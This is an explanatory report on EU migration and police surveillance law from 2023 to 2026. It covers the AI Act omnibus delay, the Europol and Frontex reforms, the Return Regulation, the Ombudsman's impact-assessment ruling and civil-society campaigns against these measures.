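- Europol is adopting machine learning and better face recognition. It planned an isolated test environment, or "sandbox", with one area where developers could test algorithms on real personal data.
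- Frontex is deploying new surveillance technology and developing systems to combine and analyse the data. Like Europol, it helps to set priorities for the EU's security research.
- The EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify asylum seekers' nationality from the way they speak.

Jones and Lanneau warn that they found "no smoking guns or big 'reveals'". Some of their most alarming examples, such as using AI to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, come from studies of possible uses, and as far as they knew, nobody was using AI for those purposes. The documents are good evidence of what officials wanted and how little they told the public, but much weaker evidence of harm. As the Deloitte plan shows, an official proposal may come to nothing.

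The documents also show agencies struggling with the Act. Frontex asked what happens when it deploys equipment that belongs to a member state, and whether the Act applies to data from a system that a state has exempted on national security grounds. The EU Asylum Agency asked whether AI used to research conditions in countries of origin would be high-risk, since caseworkers quote the resulting reports in asylum decisions. The answers determine who is responsible for a system and whether the main safeguards apply.

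### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission was supposed to issue guidelines to clear up some of this uncertainty, and it consulted on the bans in late 2024. According to Jones and Lanneau, Statewatch was among the civil society organisations that called for guidelines centred on fundamental rights. The Supervisor's comments on emotion recognition and administrative offences come from a submission to the same consultation.

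The campaigners had limited influence through the Commission's guidelines, because guidelines interpret the law and cannot rewrite it. The Commission could not, for example, extend the ban on emotion recognition at work to borders. The campaigners could still influence how it interpreted ambiguous text, such as the police exception on biometric categorisation.

The Commission also had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. These matter more for migration because they should explain when a developer can use the self-exemption. Five months later, EU legislators were still citing delayed guidance as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

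### The AI omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, on 19 November 2025. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and guidance were late, member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities, and compliance would have cost more than expected. According to the recitals, the changes do not reduce protection. The coalition objected to the original timetable in 2024, arguing that authorities would keep testing and deploying harmful systems until the rules applied, and the longer delay strengthens this objection.

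The official reasons for the delay are more convincing for a company waiting for a technical standard than for a migration authority. An asylum office can assess how a tool might affect applicants without a standard, yet the omnibus postpones that duty too. The lack of supervisors is a better reason, although authorities could have begun the assessments before anyone was ready to inspect them.

The 2030 deadline for the large-scale databases did not change. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes the same wording from the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The omnibus changed the next paragraph of Article 111, which covers other high-risk systems already in use. These are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, and the cut-off date for being "already in use" moved with the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must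 still comply by 2 August 2030.

According to a recital, this grace period covers a whole type and model once one unit is lawfully on the market. If a company sells a border surveillance system to one country before December 2027, other countries could buy the same model in 2029 and use it without meeting the high-risk duties until August 2030. This may matter more for migration technology than the 16-month delay.

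It is less clear when the duty to register systems takes effect. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to register is in Section 5, so formally it has applied since August 2026. However, Section 1 contains the rules that make a system high-risk, so authorities probably don't have to register anything before December 2027. The omnibus also shortens the register entries for systems that developers themselves have exempted. These entries no longer have to include a summary of the reasons or the countries where the system is available, though supervisors can still request the full assessment.

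The legislators reopened Article 5 and added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The legislators did not add the bans the coalition wanted on profiling migrants or using forecasts to stop them.

One amendment could help test the coalition's argument about discrimination. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The omnibus extends this permission to the authorities that use the systems. A border authority could then check whether an indicator based on nationality works as a proxy for ethnic origin, but the amendment does not require it to.

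## Campaigns against new police, deportation and border laws, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act sets conditions for AI systems, but other laws determine what data an authority can collect, whom it can search and which agencies see the results. A campaign that fails to get a tool banned can still try to deny authorities the data or legal power they need to use it. This became the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's main work after the Act passed without bans on profiling migrants or on forecasting. The change of focus had begun slightly earlier. On 7 February 2024, five weeks before the Parliament approved the AI Act, the Commission received a letter on EDRi's behalf about a new package of anti-smuggling laws.

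The coalition also hardened its demands. It had drafted amendments to the AI Act, but it asked legislators to reject most of the later laws because it regards more police data on migrants as harmful in itself. That position is consistent, but it gives negotiators little they can use, whereas a member of the Parliament could have copied the AI Act amendments word for word.

### The anti-smuggling package

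On 28 November 2023, the Commission proposed two laws against migrant smuggling. The Facilitation Directive would redefine the crime of helping people to enter, cross or stay in the EU irregularly. The coalition was more concerned about the other law, a regulation on Europol. It would oblige national police to send Europol more information, expand the agency's work with biometric data and let it deploy staff to support operations.

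The European Commission later defended the package in a reply to the European Ombudsman. It said that the existing rules were over twenty years old, that smugglers were changing their methods, and that member states were sharing too little information with Europol, a problem voluntary cooperation could not fix. It reported more than 442,000 irregular border crossings in 2023, 17% more than in 2022, and at least 3,129 deaths and disappearances in the Mediterranean. Police had arrested 6,801 suspected smugglers, almost twice as many as the year before.

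These figures show a growing problem, but they don't show that giving Europol more data would reduce it. The Commission treated the rise in arrests as evidence that police needed more support. An opponent could equally argue that police had nearly doubled their arrests under the old rules.

In April 2024, Statewatch published a critique of the Commission's evidence for the Europol regulation, saying the Commission had barely analysed the effect on individual rights. It then helped draft the coalition's February 2025 position paper. The coalition argued that people turn to smugglers because they have no legal route, so more policing makes journeys more dangerous and leaves the smuggling business intact. This is plausible but hard to test, because enforcement, demand and conditions along the routes change at the same time.

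The coalition also suspected that the proposal was a "trojan horse" for giving Europol more money, staff and equipment outside the normal negotiations on the EU's long-term budget. The legal text cannot prove that motive, but Statewatch had pointed out that the new powers covered every type of crime in Europol's remit, not just smuggling and trafficking. In the final regulation, the powers over biometric data do have this wider scope. The regulation also adds a crime unrelated to migration, the violation of EU sanctions.

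On 11 March 2025, the coalition and Equinox published a joint letter, which had 168 signatories according to EDRi's *Stop Europol's Trojan Horse* (2025). Statewatch's *Call to reject new EU laws* lists Statewatch as a signatory and as one of the coalition members that initiated the letter. The signatories asked the Parliament to reject the Europol regulation and amend the directive. They wanted smuggling defined as a for-profit activity and a binding exemption for migrants, their families and people who help them for humanitarian reasons.

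The Parliament's civil liberties committee adopted its position on 20 May 2025 by 56 votes to 10, with 3 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *Stronger role for Europol in fight against smuggling networks* reported. National governments had already cut the proposal heavily, and the committee went further by removing deployments of Europol staff outside the EU. Protect Not Surveil's *LIBE vote on Europol reform blow to the Commission* (2025) welcomed the cuts but still called for the proposal to be rejected.

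After the trilogue, the committee approved the negotiated text by 59 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 25 November 2025, by 556 votes to 74 according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Enhancing police cooperation*. The campaign for rejection had therefore made little headway, as the number of committee members voting against was ten in both May and November.

### The final Europol regulation

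The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2611* (2025) dates from 16 December 2025. It entered into force on 11 January 2026, as Riehle (2026), in *New Amending Europol Regulation In Force*, noted. It makes four main changes:

- Europol's existing smuggling centre becomes a permanent European Centre Against Migrant Smuggling, which includes representatives of Frontex and of Eurojust, the EU's criminal justice agency.
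- Member states that take part in a joint operational task force must send Europol all relevant information without delay. A state that hosts Europol staff must also open its national databases to them where possible and where its own law allows.
- Immigration officers whom member states post abroad must pass relevant information to Europol, directly or through national police.
- Europol must help national police to process biometric data, including by developing tools.

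States can still withhold information in some circumstances. Europol also gets 50 more staff and an extra €50 million, including €20 million for biometrics, according to CDE Almería's *EU backs reinforced Europol role on migrant smuggling and trafficking*.

Protect Not Surveil's *European Parliament backs Europol expansion* (2025) warned of "unprecedented powers" to collect and process data, including facial recognition data, and to share it even with authoritarian governments. This overstates the change. Europol could already process biometric data, and the regulation refers to an existing rule for transfers to countries without adequate data protection. Europol staff cannot use coercion or carry out investigative measures themselves, and they deploy to a member state only at its request.

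The bigger change is in the amount of data Europol will receive and the money it has to analyse it. The coalition had described this more accurately after the May vote, when it objected that the Parliament was legitimising and expanding surveillance that Europol already carried out.

### The missing impact assessment

The Commission's guidelines call for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects, but the Commission did not carry one out for either anti-smuggling law, citing urgency. EDRi and PICUM complained to the Ombudsman on behalf of the coalition in November 2024, and the Ombudsman examined the case together with complaints about farm policy and corporate sustainability rules.

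The European Ombudsman issued its *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* on 25 November 2025, the same day that the Parliament approved the Europol regulation. The Ombudsman found that shortcomings across the three cases together amounted to maladministration. The guidelines did not define urgency, so the Commission's leadership could in principle declare anything urgent. The Commission had also failed to keep proper records of its decisions to skip the assessments. It should have published the analytical papers that replace them within three months, but took about four and a half months for the Europol regulation and five and a half for the directive.

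The Commission replied that the guidelines are internal instructions that do not legally bind it, and that it had relied on earlier evaluations and consultations. As evidence of urgency, it cited its president's visit to Lampedusa on 17 September 2023, after more than 8,000 people had reached the Italian island in three days. But she had already announced the legislation on 13 September. A full assessment might well have delayed the proposal by months, but that would have been short compared with the two years legislators then took to adopt the Europol regulation.

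The coalition was right that the Commission had not prepared properly, but it overstated some of its claims. EDRi's *Migrant smuggling laws* reported that the Commission had skipped public consultations and evidence gathering. The Commission held no public consultation, but the Ombudsman specifically criticised a lack of balanced consultation only in the other two cases. The coalition's claim that the regulation passed "without any impact assessment" also leaves out the Parliament's substitute assessment, which the coalition had cited in March. The Ombudsman did not rule on whether the new powers were lawful or proportionate.

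The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the case on 23 June 2026. The Commission had promised to record and publish its reasons for future exemptions and had listed criteria for urgency, including a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The complainants considered the criteria too vague, and this one would cover almost any proposal the Commission's leadership wanted quickly. The Ombudsman found the planned steps unclear but saw no grounds for further inquiries.

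The Facilitation Directive has taken longer. Euronews' *How Ceuta revived the EU's debate over anti-smuggling law* (2026) described it as still stalled in August 2026. A later vote moved it forward, according to *S&Ds* (2026), a statement by the Parliament's centre-left S&D Group.

### The Return Regulation

On the day the coalition published its joint letter on smuggling, the Commission proposed the Return Regulation, a common set of rules for deporting people without a right to stay. The regulation was meant to increase the share of people who leave after being ordered to. Twelve coalition members, including Statewatch, responded in June 2025 with an open letter that went through the draft article by article and asked the Commission to withdraw it.

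| Articles | What the draft provided for, according to the letter | What the signatories expected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A duty to step up the detection of undocumented people | Racial profiling, helped by mobile biometric scanners |
| 6 | "Security risk" as a broader ground for enforcing deportation | Opaque, automated risk assessments |
| 7 to 9 | A standard European Return Order, shared through the Schengen Information System | Access by thousands of police officers, and data leaks |
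| 23, 31 and 32 | Up to 24 months' detention instead of 18, electronic monitoring, and duties to live in a set area or report to officials | GPS tagging and other intrusive monitoring |
| 38 to 41 | Data sharing with police and non-EU countries, including health and criminal records | Use of the data for other purposes, with no effective remedy |

The objections to data sharing and return orders follow fairly directly from these provisions, while those about detection and security risk are predictions about how authorities would use their powers. A duty to find undocumented people gives officers a reason to stop anyone who looks foreign, but the signatories wrote only that profiling would "likely" rely on more surveillance technology. If an authority used AI to assess security risk, the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably apply from December 2027.

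GPS tagging is harder to argue against than detention because a tag restricts a person less than a cell does. The signatories called it de facto detention and pointed out that authorities could use it to extend control beyond the 24-month limit on detention. The second point is their strongest argument, because a tag used after that limit does not spare anyone detention.

The Commission had again not published an impact assessment. PICUM (2026) complained separately to the Ombudsman that the Commission had not explained why an assessment was impossible or said whether anyone had formally approved an exemption.

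The Parliament approved the regulation on 17 June 2026. Euronews' *EU Parliament approves 'strictest-ever' migration law* (2026) reported that it was the EU's toughest migration law yet. More than 200 organisations had petitioned against it. In EDRi's *What you need to know about the EU's new digital deportation regime* (2026), the coalition described Article 23a, which allows national authorities to raid homes, search other "relevant premises", seize phones and take biometric data by force as a last resort. The June 2025 letter had not mentioned these powers, and the article's number suggests that legislators inserted it during the negotiations, making the text more intrusive.

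The coalition objected that not every member state would require a judge to approve a raid. On forced biometrics, it cited a 2018 report by the medical charity Médecins du Monde on Belgian police's degrading treatment of migrants who had refused to give fingerprints. It also expected authorities to buy more tools for breaking into locked phones, such as those made by the Israeli company Cellebrite.

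The coalition exaggerates when it describes the seizure power as covering "literally anything from anyone", because the items must be relevant, although the searching officers will be the first to judge relevance. Courts may also narrow the power. Germany's Federal Administrative Court has already ruled that the asylum office could not routinely search applicants' phones without a specific reason.

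By November 2026, the coalition was describing the regulation as adopted. Of the provisions it had contested in 2025, the effort to find undocumented people most clearly remains, and Article 23a reinforces it. Data transfers to non-EU countries also appear to remain part of the plan, since an October 2026 proposal on digital case management provides for sending those countries biometric and health data. The coalition says in general terms that authorities will use digital tools to restrict people's movements. This is consistent with GPS tagging, but it does not show what conditions the final text sets for tagging or how that text treats security-risk assessments.

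### Frontex

In 2025, the Commission asked for views on new rules for Frontex. #ProtectNotSurveil submitted a response in September, with contributions from EDRi, Equinox, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network. Statewatch was not listed as a contributor, but the footnotes cite a 2023 report on Europe's "techno-borders" from its website.

The contributors' most detailed argument was about how Frontex handles personal data. Under the existing rules, Frontex can process personal data for criminal investigations only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of involvement in cross-border crime. A 2022 audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor found that Frontex had systematically collected information in "debriefing interviews" with newly arrived migrants and sent it in bulk to Europol without checking whether each transfer was strictly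 necessary. In January 2025, the Supervisor reprimanded Frontex for a severe breach of the Frontex regulation.

The Commission described the data rules as complex and incomplete. The contributors replied that the rules were clear and that Frontex had broken them. The reprimand supports the contributors on this point, though clear rules can still hamper legitimate work.

The contributors also wanted Frontex to lose much of its influence over EU research funding. Frontex helps to choose research topics, test the results and bring products to market. The Commission's research agency heavily redacts the project documents it releases. The contributors concluded that no oversight structure could prevent abuses by Frontex and questioned whether it should exist. The Commission was asking how to reform Frontex, so this conclusion made it easy for the Commission to set their response aside.

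The Commission proposed the new Frontex regulation on 27 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026), Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, promised a reaction force that could deploy within 24 hours and an agency that would "spot risks early". The Commission also reported that irregular crossings had more than halved in two years and that the return rate had risen to over 30%. The Return Regulation can explain little of these changes, because the Parliament had approved it only four months earlier.

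The coalition set out its objections in EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre* (2026). Frontex's budget would almost double to nearly €12 billion for 2028 to 2034. A deportation centre would predict how many returns each country needs to carry out and help arrange them. Frontex could also deport people from one non-EU country to another. A second centre would monitor social media for suspicious trends in migration and feed the results into the agency's risk analysis. The proposal would also write the debriefing interviews into law and let Europol routinely consult personal data that Frontex collects.

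These last two changes best explain why the coalition now concentrates on agency mandates. The Supervisor could reprimand Frontex because its practice went beyond what its regulation allowed. If legislators expand the regulation, the same practice may become lawful, and opponents will have to rely on general data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The coalition's comparison of the new Frontex with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, is less convincing. ICE arrests and detains people itself, while most of the tasks the coalition lists for Frontex are coordination, data analysis and transport. The coalition also objected that Frontex wants to become a "trusted flagger" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and called this an extrajudicial power to police the internet. Platforms must give priority to reports from trusted flaggers,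 but they still decide whether to remove the content. They may delete lawful posts, such as advice for asylum seekers, to avoid trouble with a public agency.

Other groups shared this concern. *Civil Society Letter Urges Commission to Withdraw Proposal Giving Frontex Powers*, published by the American digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) on 16 November 2026, calls on the Commission to withdraw the plan. The Parliament and the Council have yet to negotiate the regulation, so any of these provisions could still change.

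### The 2026 Europol proposal

The Commission proposed another Europol regulation on 24 June 2026, less than six months after the anti-smuggling reform entered into force and one day after the Ombudsman closed its case about that reform. Statewatch analysed the new proposal under its own name in *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), by Romain Lanneau, who also co-wrote *Automating Authority*.

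According to Lanneau, Europol can currently store data in its operational system only on specific categories of people, such as suspects and victims, and only in connection with existing investigations. The proposal would let it collect data on people with no link to an investigation and then decide whether the data is relevant, which he calls "fishing for data". Europol would also become a hub for information from private companies, and could take part in research under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. The 2022 Europol regulation barred it from bidding for such projects.

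The Commission argues that the changes would end manual handling of data, speed up the exchange of intelligence and free national police for their core work. It also wants Europol to lead the EU in AI-driven policing. Automation could save much staff time, but the proposal describes safeguards as "administrative burdens", according to Lanneau. Some of those safeguards exist to make officers justify keeping a person's data.

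Lanneau also cites former Europol officials who told journalists in May 2026 that the agency had run "shadow systems" outside its data protection rules for years. If the officials are right, relaxing those rules would reward an agency that had already ignored them.

The proposal covers policing in general, but combined with the Frontex reform it could heavily affect migrants. Frontex could interview someone who has just come ashore, and Europol could then consult the record and perhaps keep it without connecting that person to a crime. This depends on the final wording of both laws, which the Parliament and the Council have not adopted.

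### Digital Borders Exposed

In November 2026, the coalition launched Digital Borders Exposed, an online map built to show how the many laws affecting the same technologies fit together. Users can start from where authorities use a technology, what type it is, what political purpose it serves or which law permits it. The last option is useful for campaigning because it directs users to the law they would need to change.

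Protect Not Surveil defines surveillance infrastructure as the laws, public money, private investment and "narratives" behind punitive migration policies. This definition is broad enough to connect a research grant to a deportation law, but it includes the coalition's view that the policies are punitive. The tool is therefore better suited to tracing how a technology became legal than to judging whether its use is justified. Visitors can report errors and submit contributions.

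Rodelli, Berthélémy, Derya Ozkul, and staff of Lafede, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and PICUM provided the content. The University of Warwick, where Ozkul works, funded the project. The acknowledgments also thank people from migrant and sea-rescue groups, including the Greek Forum of Migrants and Sea-Watch. Neither list includes Statewatch, though the coalition may have used Statewatch's research, as it did for the Frontex response.
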